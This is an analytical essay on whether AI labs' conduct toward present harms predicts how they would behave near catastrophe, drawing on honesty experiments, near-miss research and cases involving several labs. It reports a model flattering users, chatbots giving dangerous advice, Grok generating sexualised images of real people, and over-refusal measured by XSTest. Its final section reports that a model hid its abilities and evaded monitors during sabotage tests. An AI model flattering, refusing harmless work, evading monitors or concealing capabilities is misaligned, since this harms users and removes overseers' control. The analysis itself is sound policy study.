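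A similar pattern could appear even if a lab's leaders aren't plotting anything. If they are careful only where customers reward it, as Karnofsky suspects, they may stop being careful once that reward ends.

A 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on employees with several tasks gives another reason to distrust good records. If an employer rewards the task it can measure, workers shift effort to it from unmeasured tasks. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

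A lab could shift effort toward the harms that outsiders can measure. Suppose it has 50 safety researchers, half working on harmful chatbot replies and half on models that deceive their testers. Journalists and regulators count harmful replies, but nobody outside the lab can measure deception. If the lab moves 15 people from deception to harmful replies, its public record improves while its preparation for catastrophe gets worse, so a good record would be a sign of poor preparation. This happens only if the two tasks compete for the same people or money. A review process that catches both problems would improve both the record and the preparation.

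### What would tell the two cases apart?

An optimist can answer Shavell by pointing out that limited liability doesn't protect executives from dying in a catastrophe. The optimist can answer Sobel and the multitask argument by saying that governments and outside evaluators will watch labs more closely as the danger grows, which would make cheating harder and some of the neglected work measurable.

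The pessimist can reply that fear restrains only people who believe in the danger, and that a lab with billions at stake has a strong motive to believe its model is safe. Amodei's promise to stop depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether it can build AI safely. Closer scrutiny may also come too late, or from a government that is itself trying to beat China.

Optimists and pessimists would both expect labs to endorse a joint slowdown, so the endorsements don't show which side is right. Better evidence would be what a lab does alone, when caution is expensive and before a scandal or government order leaves it little choice. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who warns that a slowdown would help America's adversaries, proposed a similar test. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just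 another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

Altman gave a possible example the day Amodei's essay appeared, when he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Giving up a share sale can be costly, but companies also postpone sales for commercial reasons, so one such decision proves little.

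A lab's launch decisions resemble the choice it would face near catastrophe more closely than experiments that raise the stakes for ordinary people, so it would help to compare several launches by the same lab. If the lab is driven by fear of catastrophe, it should delay longer when safety tests give worse results, even if a rival has caught up. Rivalry would instead shorten the delays as the rival gained ground, even when the results were just as bad. A launch with alarming test results and a rival close behind would therefore be the most informative. Outsiders seldom see both the results and the reasons for a delay. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could supply that evidence if they are free to publish what they find.

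## Do people and organisations act differently when more is at stake?

Outsiders see too few of a lab's launches to tell how rising stakes affect its conduct. Researchers can test this more directly in ordinary people, by offering them the same choice for different sums of money. They can seldom run such experiments on whole organisations, but they have studied how airlines and NASA respond to warnings, and how some organisations prepare to work under pressure.

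### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people become less honest when dishonesty pays better. Research assistants walked into banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries and handed employees 17,303 "lost" wallets. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and hurried off. The wallets were transparent cases, so the employee could see a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for each country's prices. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

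In a study of lost wallets in 40 countries, employees reported 51 percent of the wallets that held money and 40 percent of those that didn't. If people cared only about money, the difference would go the other way. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the countries and significantly lower in none. In the United States, Britain and Poland, some wallets held a larger sum, $94.15, and the rate for those was higher still.

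Money in a wallet raised the reporting rate by about the same amount whether or not a security camera or another person was present, so fear of getting caught probably wasn't the reason. Employees were not reporting the wallets and keeping the cash either, since the wallets researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of the money. In surveys, people did not expect a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

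Cohn and colleagues instead suggest that people were motivated by concern for the owner and reluctance to see themselves as thieves. In the same three countries, including a key, which was useful only to the owner, raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. A larger sum therefore made dishonesty both more profitable and more uncomfortable, and the discomfort seems to have had the stronger effect.

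This mechanism works only when people feel that they are doing something dishonest, like stealing. A lab that hid a test result showing its model could help make a weapon would know it was deceiving people. But an executive who accepts a hopeful reading of an ambiguous result may not feel dishonest, however great the danger. The wallet study therefore gives more reason for optimism about deliberate concealment than about the sincere misjudgement that Vaughan found behind the Challenger launch.

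The study is also relevant to the ranking claim. It divided the countries into four groups by how often people reported wallets without money, and adding money raised the rate by a similar number of points in each group. If individual countries followed that pattern, one with a rate of 20 percent without money would rise to about 31 percent, and one at 60 percent would rise to about 71 percent. Someone who had seen only the results for wallets without money would have underestimated both countries' rates with money but ranked the countries correctly. If high stakes made every lab more careful by a similar amount, the labs' records would still show which was the most careful. But each country's figure averages about 400 wallets, so it is much steadier than a record of one lab's few decisions. Each wallet also went to one employee, so the study can't show whether the same person acts consistently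 at different stakes.

Almost nobody predicted the result. The researchers asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to forecast American reporting rates, and offered the public a cash prize for the most accurate forecasts.

| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported in the US, Britain and Poland | Public's average forecast for the US | Economists' average forecast for the US |
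|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Only 18 percent of the public and 29 percent of the economists predicted that the rate would rise with the amount of money. The public gave too much weight to self-interest. Anyone who predicts a lab's conduct from its incentives alone could make the same mistake.

Later disputes about the study mostly concern China, where people reported 7 percent of the wallets without money. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment there and got a similar response by email, but they recovered many more wallets because employees had kept them safe. They attributed the difference to China's collectivist culture. Critics, including one of the original researchers, traced that conclusion to a statistical error. *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, explains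 why the critics were right about the error. The dispute did not concern the effect of money.

A different Chinese study raises a doubt about that effect. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, asked 1,052 people to imagine receiving one of the wallets. As elsewhere, money increased their fear of seeming like a thief. But they were more likely to suspect a scam if the wallet held no money than if it held a lot. In China, at least, people may report fuller wallets partly because they find them less suspicious. The team's field experiment could not test this, because none of its wallets contained money.

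The wallet result also seems unusual. *To Steal or Not to Steal* cites a review that found only 14 field experiments in 40 years of research on stealing and dishonesty about money. In most of them, people behaved worse when they stood to gain more and were less likely to get caught. Although the wallet study is very large, we can't safely conclude from it that higher stakes generally make people more honest.

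### Private dice

In laboratory experiments on lying, the size of the stakes makes little difference. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and gets more money for reporting a higher one. The researchers can't prove that a particular person lied, but they can estimate how much a group exaggerated by comparing its reports with how often each number should come up.

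If the game pays $1 for each point reported on a die roll, honest people earn $3.50 on average, and people who always claim a six earn $6. Participants in the pooled studies took a little under a quarter of the extra money that lying could bring, so in this game they would earn about $4.09 on average.

The most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Participants averaged 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the average honest payoff and 1 is the most that lying could earn. Each extra dollar at stake lowered this score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies, but raised it by 0.003 in comparisons between groups within a study. Over $50, that would be a fall of 0.25 or a rise of 0.15, so the direction is uncertain, but even the rise would bring the average only to about 0.38.

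The risk of exposure seems to matter more than the amount of money at stake. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy, who ran the $50 games, found that people did cheat more for higher pay when they had no reason to fear exposure. In new experiments that Abeler and colleagues ran with more than 1,600 people, participants exaggerated less when the researchers could see the true result. People also lied more when a lie was more plausible. When the researchers raised the chance of a winning draw from 10 to 60 percent, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points.

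AI labs often test their own models and report the results. If most models pass a safety test, a false report of a pass will arouse little suspicion, much like a false claim of winning when most people win. These experiments suggest that letting outsiders see the results may encourage honesty more than serious danger does.

The sums in all these experiments are tiny by a lab's standards. The $2 trillion market in the earlier example of two competing labs is about 20 billion times the largest sum in a wallet, and a pattern that holds up to $50 may well fail before the stakes reach $2 trillion. The participants also mostly decided alone, while a lab's leaders decide together and share in the proceeds. Hung and colleagues mention earlier research in which groups became more dishonest as their joint profit grew.

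### Narrow escapes

The people in these experiments knew what was at stake. Staff in an organisation often have to infer it from warnings such as near misses, and they may draw the wrong lesson. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that people tend to count a near miss as a success, so they feel safer and take more risk afterwards. In one of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. All of them received data on failures, but the one group that also read about earlier near misses was more willing to take the risk.

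Escaping disaster can be a good reason for confidence if nobody knows how large the risk is. Suppose half of all rovers have a 10 percent chance of breaking down in a storm and the other half have a 40 percent chance. A rover that gets through three storms is probably one of the sturdier ones, so its estimated risk in a fourth falls from 25 to 17 percent. But if engineers already know that a rover's risk is 40 percent, surviving three storms doesn't change the estimate. A lab that has released ten models without a disaster has also learned something, but less than it might think, because its next model will be more capable than the previous ten.

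A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people take more risk if they think of the event as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they think of it as one that almost did.

Airlines have improved after some near misses but not others. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 to test which events led airlines to improve. Airlines learned from their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near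 miss if it was of a recognised type that they knew had caused accidents before.

In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet ran off the end of a short runway in Burbank, California, broke through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had come in steeply and fast, which investigators called a "slam dunk" landing. Such landings had worked before, so they had seemed acceptable until the crash.

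This pattern is worrying for AI labs because a new kind of catastrophe wouldn't belong to any category that has caused accidents before. A lab might respond well to a leak of private data, which everyone recognises as dangerous, but ignore odd behaviour in a model because it has never caused harm. The stakes would be much higher in the second case, but that wouldn't make anyone more careful if nobody saw that the behaviour could lead to a catastrophe.

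The study that comes closest to varying the stakes within one organisation is about NASA. In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Madsen and colleagues analysed anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions. The reports cover 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Staff reported more near misses when more was at stake in a project, and also when NASA's leaders put more emphasis on safety relative to other goals. The researchers found the same two effects in laboratory experiments. Important missions may have more parts that can fail and more engineers watching them, which could explain why they produced more reports at NASA, but not the experimental results.

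This is evidence that people pay more attention when the stakes are higher. But reporting a problem is easier than delaying a launch because of it, and none of these missions carried a crew. The space shuttle Columbia carried seven astronauts, and its managers still dismissed the danger from the foam strike that destroyed it. BYU News notes that similar strikes had happened on at least seven earlier launches, and that Columbia flew at a time when NASA reported few near misses. In this case, high stakes did not make up for a weak commitment to safety. Nobody has observed how one organisation behaves both when little is at stake and when civilisation is in danger, so any forecast for AI labs has to extrapolate well beyond the NASA evidence.

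### Organisations that train for the switch

Some organisations deliberately change how they work as the danger rises. In 1991 the political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious failures. Their examples included American air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

In calm periods, these organisations look like ordinary bureaucracies, with ranks and written procedures. When work gets busier, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill. In an air traffic control centre, colleagues gather around the controller with the busiest airspace, watch for planes on a collision course and make suggestions, while supervisors give few orders. On an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing. In an emergency, the crew take rehearsed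 roles, and the usual ranks return once it is over.

An aircraft carrier's crew work differently under pressure than on quiet days, so an observer who had seen only the quiet days could badly misjudge how they would act in danger. But the crew have practised their emergency routines many times when nothing was wrong. Those drills are part of the carrier's track record and a good basis for predicting how the crew will act in a real emergency.

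Another basis for prediction is how staff treat small faults. In an interview with Coutu, a senior editor at Harvard Business Review, the organisational theorist Karl Weick said that high-reliability organisations stand out because they detect "incredibly weak warning signs" and then act decisively. Nuclear plant operators, for example, take note when an automatic system does not respond as expected. This care over small faults is one way they prevent large accidents. If AI labs work similarly, an observer can learn more from how a lab follows up a strange test result than from how it handles complaints about rude chatbot replies.

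One objection is that the organisations La Porte and Consolini studied could be careful without losing business to competitors. The US Navy gets its budget from Congress and loses no customers if it calls off a landing. Air traffic controllers can keep planes on the ground without a rival taking over their airspace. An AI lab that stops a launch may lose revenue and staff to a competitor. Airlines compete and are still very safe, but they all have to obey the same safety rules, which limits how much any of them can gain by being less careful.

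La Porte and Consolini picked organisations already known for reliability and had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many others trained just as hard and had disasters anyway. Carrier crews also launch and land aircraft many times a day and find out within seconds whether they did it properly, whereas a lab releases only a few major models a year and may take months to discover what one of them can do.

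Labs could still copy the training. A lab can decide in advance who may halt a training run or a launch without an executive's approval, and hold unannounced drills. It might tell the engineer on duty on a Saturday night that a model appears to be evading its monitoring, and time how long it takes to shut the model down. When OpenAI's researchers accidentally trained a model to write sexually explicit text, the run continued while they slept. A regulator could ask to see the drill results. A lab that had never held a drill would have little basis for promising that it could stop in time.

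## How have labs handled present harms?

Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese lab that makes the Qwen models, told the Future of Life Institute that it had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year and could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI had a real emergency in April 2025, when it had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. Labs have published little about their drills, so outsiders mostly judge the labs by real cases like this one. To learn from these cases, an observer has to distinguish carelessness from a deliberate decision to accept a risk that critics would not accept.

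### Leniency and carelessness

Altman defended leniency in October 2025, when he announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive to protect people with mental-health problems, which made it less useful to the many users who had none. After an outcry, he added that OpenAI was not the "elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age ratings for films. He also said OpenAI would put safety ahead of freedom for teenagers and treat users in a mental-health crisis differently from others.

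Refusals can also do harm. A nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal may need the answer to keep a patient alive. Researchers measure this problem with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The Future of Life Institute lists results for eight labs' models on XSTest and on a separate test of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored highest on the separate test (0.94 out of 1) but lowest on XSTest (0.46). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 on the separate test and 0.94 on XSTest. A model can therefore refuse most harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, and a high refusal rate alone is poor evidence that a lab is careful.

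Careful people can disagree about whether a chatbot should write erotica for adults, but they are much less likely to disagree about a lab that breaks its own promise, launches without testing for a fault its own rules forbid, or leaves a known fault in place for weeks. Suppose half of all labs are careless. If 60 percent of careless labs and 50 percent of careful ones would allow erotica, learning that a lab allows it raises the probability that the lab is careless from 50 to only 55 percent. If 50 percent of careless labs and 10 percent of careful ones would be slow to repair a serious fault, learning that a lab was slow raises that probability from 50 to 83 percent.

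Altman's defence also covers only adults who choose a risk for themselves. It does not cover children, or a woman when a stranger asks a chatbot to undress her in a photograph. Even when the users are consenting adults, a lab that promises to keep children out has to check ages reliably.

### Harmful content and misuse

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released its flattering update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in this model for some time, and researchers were studying users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process didn't include tests for either problem. Adler told Fortune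 (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. Managers weighed this against good results on automated tests and approval from the small group of users who had tried the update, and they chose to launch. Like the engineers who advised against launching Challenger, the testers had no numbers to support their worry.

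OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. On 2 May it published a detailed account that called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that bad behaviour by a model could block future launches, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Although the decision to launch counts against OpenAI, its quick and candid response counts in its favour.

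OpenAI already had tests that could block a launch, mainly for misuse by malicious users, and it checked whether its most capable models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It admitted that its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized". The sycophancy failure is therefore weak evidence about the biological checks. But OpenAI's tests for deception were also weaker, since it had used them more to track progress than to block launches. This gap is more worrying than the flattery because a model that deceives its developers could be much harder to control.

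Lawsuits accuse OpenAI of removing safeguards. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege that the company deliberately removed long-standing safety protocols in the weeks and months before his death, and they cite internal policy documents. A Texas couple allege that their 19-year-old son died of an overdose after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine the herbal drug kratom with a sedative. They say OpenAI had removed a safeguard that would have ended such conversations. OpenAI responded to the couple that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and said it has since replaced the version their son used and added safeguards developed with clinicians. If a court finds that OpenAI knowingly removed protections, that will be much stronger evidence of carelessness than the deaths themselves.

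Thirty-three coordinated lawsuits were pending against OpenAI in California by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, four months after Florida did, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The adult-freedom defence does not apply to the accusation about the pledge. The eight states' suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones.

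OpenAI has improved its protections, though it did so after these deaths and under legal pressure. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it had run a new kind of mental-health test before each launch since GPT-5.3.

In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's ChatGPT conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account, eight months before the attack. The suspect opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect.

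OpenAI first replied that the account had not shown a credible or imminent plan, which was its threshold for contacting the police. Altman later apologised, and the company loosened its criteria. The threshold was partly a value judgement, because a lower one would send police to the homes of more people who were only writing fiction or venting anger. But OpenAI had already decided that this person should not use ChatGPT, and its failure to enforce that decision is better evidence of carelessness than its choice of threshold.

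Anthropic handled a different kind of misuse better. In September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases. It banned the accounts, alerted victims and authorities, and published a report, though critics said the report lacked the technical detail needed to check its claims. As with the Tylenol recall, the culprits were outsiders, which made it easier for the company to be open.

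In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages an error and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, so the rule is harder to explain as an oversight than a missing test would be. Another review by the same people might not have helped.

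Court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had personally approved minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbot companions despite repeated warnings from Meta's staff. Meta said that New Mexico's attorney general, who brought the case, had picked documents selectively. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The verdict does not establish who approved the companions, because it covers Meta's platforms generally and Meta had asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots from the trial. In August 2026, Meta also settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media.

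Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced similar complaints earlier. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a drastic remedy for a product popular with teenagers, but it was slow to arrive, coming about a year after the suit. The parties settled Garcia's case and four others in 2026, so no court decided who was at fault.

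Garcia had called Google a co-creator of the chatbot because it had supplied money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Google also faces a suit over its own chatbot, Gemini, from the father of a 36-year-old man who killed himself in October 2025. Google says Gemini told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. If so, the safeguard worked as designed but did not prevent the death, which leaves open whether Google should have built a stronger one.

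xAI's response to sexualised images was slower than OpenAI's response to flattery, though the harm was more obvious. In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised and that 23,000 of those showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The figure for children implies about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

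The company had reason to expect this. Former employees told The Washington Post (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*) that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could make sexual images of children and celebrities. The Independent also reported that xAI's whole safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess its own risks every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

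On 28 December Grok shared a sexualised image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) found no official acknowledgement by 2 January, only an apology that a user had prompted Grok to write. On 4 January X warned that it would punish users who made illegal content. xAI then limited the image tool to paying subscribers, which lawmakers and victims called insulting (Nolan, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, 9 January 2026).

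X did not block such edits for all users until 14 January, 17 days after the image of the girls. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update within five days of starting to release it. Technical difficulty does not explain X's delay, because xAI could have switched off the image tool while it built a better filter. The January block was also incomplete. According to DW, X's safety team said it now blocked users from generating images of real people in underwear wherever that was illegal, which left the feature available elsewhere. Reporters could still undress people with the separate Grok app.

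State attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January said these measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Users who make such images share the blame, but that does not excuse a company for ignoring warnings that they would make them.

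In early December 2026, investigations by the European Commission and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, were still open. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon had become the first US states to sue over the images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). They sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, for allegedly misleading the public about Grok's safety.

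Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) also describes a quick repair. Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their users' age, but only under specific conditions. X fixed the problem immediately when Ofcom told it, and Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. X can therefore act fast on a small, well-defined fault when a regulator that can fine it is watching. A forecast of X's conduct when the danger is greater would have to account for how closely regulators will be watching then.

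### Privacy

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained its models on consumers' conversations only if the users agreed or if it had flagged the conversation for breaking its rules. Under terms it introduced that month, it trains on these conversations unless the user switches off a privacy setting. Anthropic said the data would help it build better models and detect harmful content more accurately. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 all nine labs it assessed trained on consumers' data by default, though several exempted business customers. Alibaba gave users no way to opt out.

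Anthropic announced the change and let users refuse, so it is poor evidence of carelessness. Someone who thinks privacy should be the default can fairly object, but that is a disagreement about values. The change does show that Anthropic will give up a protective policy its competitors don't share. This matters for a forecast because labs would also face pressure to match their rivals if a safety measure became expensive.

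In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, without a password. It held more than a million records, including users' conversations and keys that could give access to other systems. DeepSeek had no public security contact, so the researchers emailed every address they could find and messaged LinkedIn profiles they guessed belonged to employees. Someone secured the database about half an hour later, but DeepSeek never replied.

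DeepSeek's open database is good evidence of carelessness at the time, because neither a belief in user freedom nor a business strategy would give a lab reason to leave one open. A lab that cannot secure its chat logs may also struggle to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, though this matters less for DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to download.

### Release timing

Release timing is harder to judge from outside, because a short test can be better than a long one. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both could be right, since a computer can repeat known tests in hours, but people may need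 weeks to find a danger that nobody has written a test for. More time would not necessarily have stopped OpenAI from releasing the flattering update, because managers launched it after testers had already noticed something odd.

Outsiders can more easily check whether a lab has published its safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later, although it had promised the US government in 2023 to publish one for every significant new release. Google said the first version was experimental and the report would come with the full launch. But millions of people could use the experimental version, and any harm it caused would have been just as real. The promise does little to protect the public if a lab can delay its report by calling a release experimental.

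OpenAI gave a different reason when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025. It said the model was not at the frontier, meaning it was no more capable than models OpenAI had already tested and released. This is a defensible way to allocate limited testing time, at least for dangers that grow with capability. It works less well for behaviour such as flattery, which can get worse without any gain in capability. Later that month, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering, and the company concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

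xAI missed a deadline it had set for itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would release an updated version within three months, but it did not do so until August. In July, before the framework was ready, it launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and co-wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a report in August, about six weeks after the launch. xAI had chosen the deadline itself and could have finished the document without inventing anything new, so missing it is better evidence of low priority than of low ability.

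The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. DeepSeek and Z.ai still had none. A framework that a lab publishes because the law requires it is weaker evidence of willingness than a voluntary one, so the lapses of 2025 may be more useful for comparing the labs than the fuller documents that followed.

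## What have labs done when their own models became dangerous?

Labs wrote their safety frameworks mainly for future models. The frameworks set danger thresholds, which are capability levels that require stronger safeguards or a halt. In 2025 and 2026, several models reached one of these thresholds or came so close that the lab could not rule it out. How the labs responded is a partial test of how they would act near catastrophe. It is a better test than how they handle chatbot complaints because it involves the same kind of danger.

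### Anthropic's stronger safeguards

Before launching Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for a model with that ability. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections, but it launched the model with them as a precaution.

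Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the protections, which include automated filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the AI governance institute GovAI, notes that, according to Karnofsky, these measures took considerable effort. So Anthropic made this effort because its framework called for it, before it was sure that the danger was real.

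Anthropic also made the security requirement easier to meet eight days before the launch. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) records that on 14 May it amended a footnote about theft by its own staff. Before the change, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Afterwards, it did not cover any sophisticated insider or any insider working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could reliably stop a spy among their own engineers. But the timing suggests that Anthropic was adjusting the standard to what it could achieve by launch day.

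In 2026 Anthropic also limited the release of Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software, to selected organisations, which could repair their own systems first. Its framework did not require this. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy listed cyberattacks only as an ability under assessment, and the February 2026 version dropped that listing. The restriction is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to take precautions than the ASL-3 protections, which it had already promised. Anthropic gave up sales to the public, at least for a time, but it also gained publicity for the model's power by treating it as too dangerous to sell.

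### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the higher threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

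Under OpenAI's framework, one way a model can count as Critical in cybersecurity is by being able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

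OpenAI had already begun to slow down because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by earning rewards) for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, then restarted it on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements.

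On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first reserving the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Only 27 days had passed since OpenAI first announced that the model might be Critical.

OpenAI had some evidence for its confidence. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. In tests that recreated the conditions of the break-in, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

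An attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters and monitoring. But its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed Astra to hide its abilities, it could do so without detection, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI noted that Astra did this mostly when told to, and that it broke fewer safety restrictions overall.

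The framework had an effect here, since a result on an internal test led within a day to a public warning and a halt to some work. It did not settle whether to release a model that was better behaved but harder to monitor. OpenAI decided that itself, and the framework's word "sufficiently" left it plenty of room for judgement.

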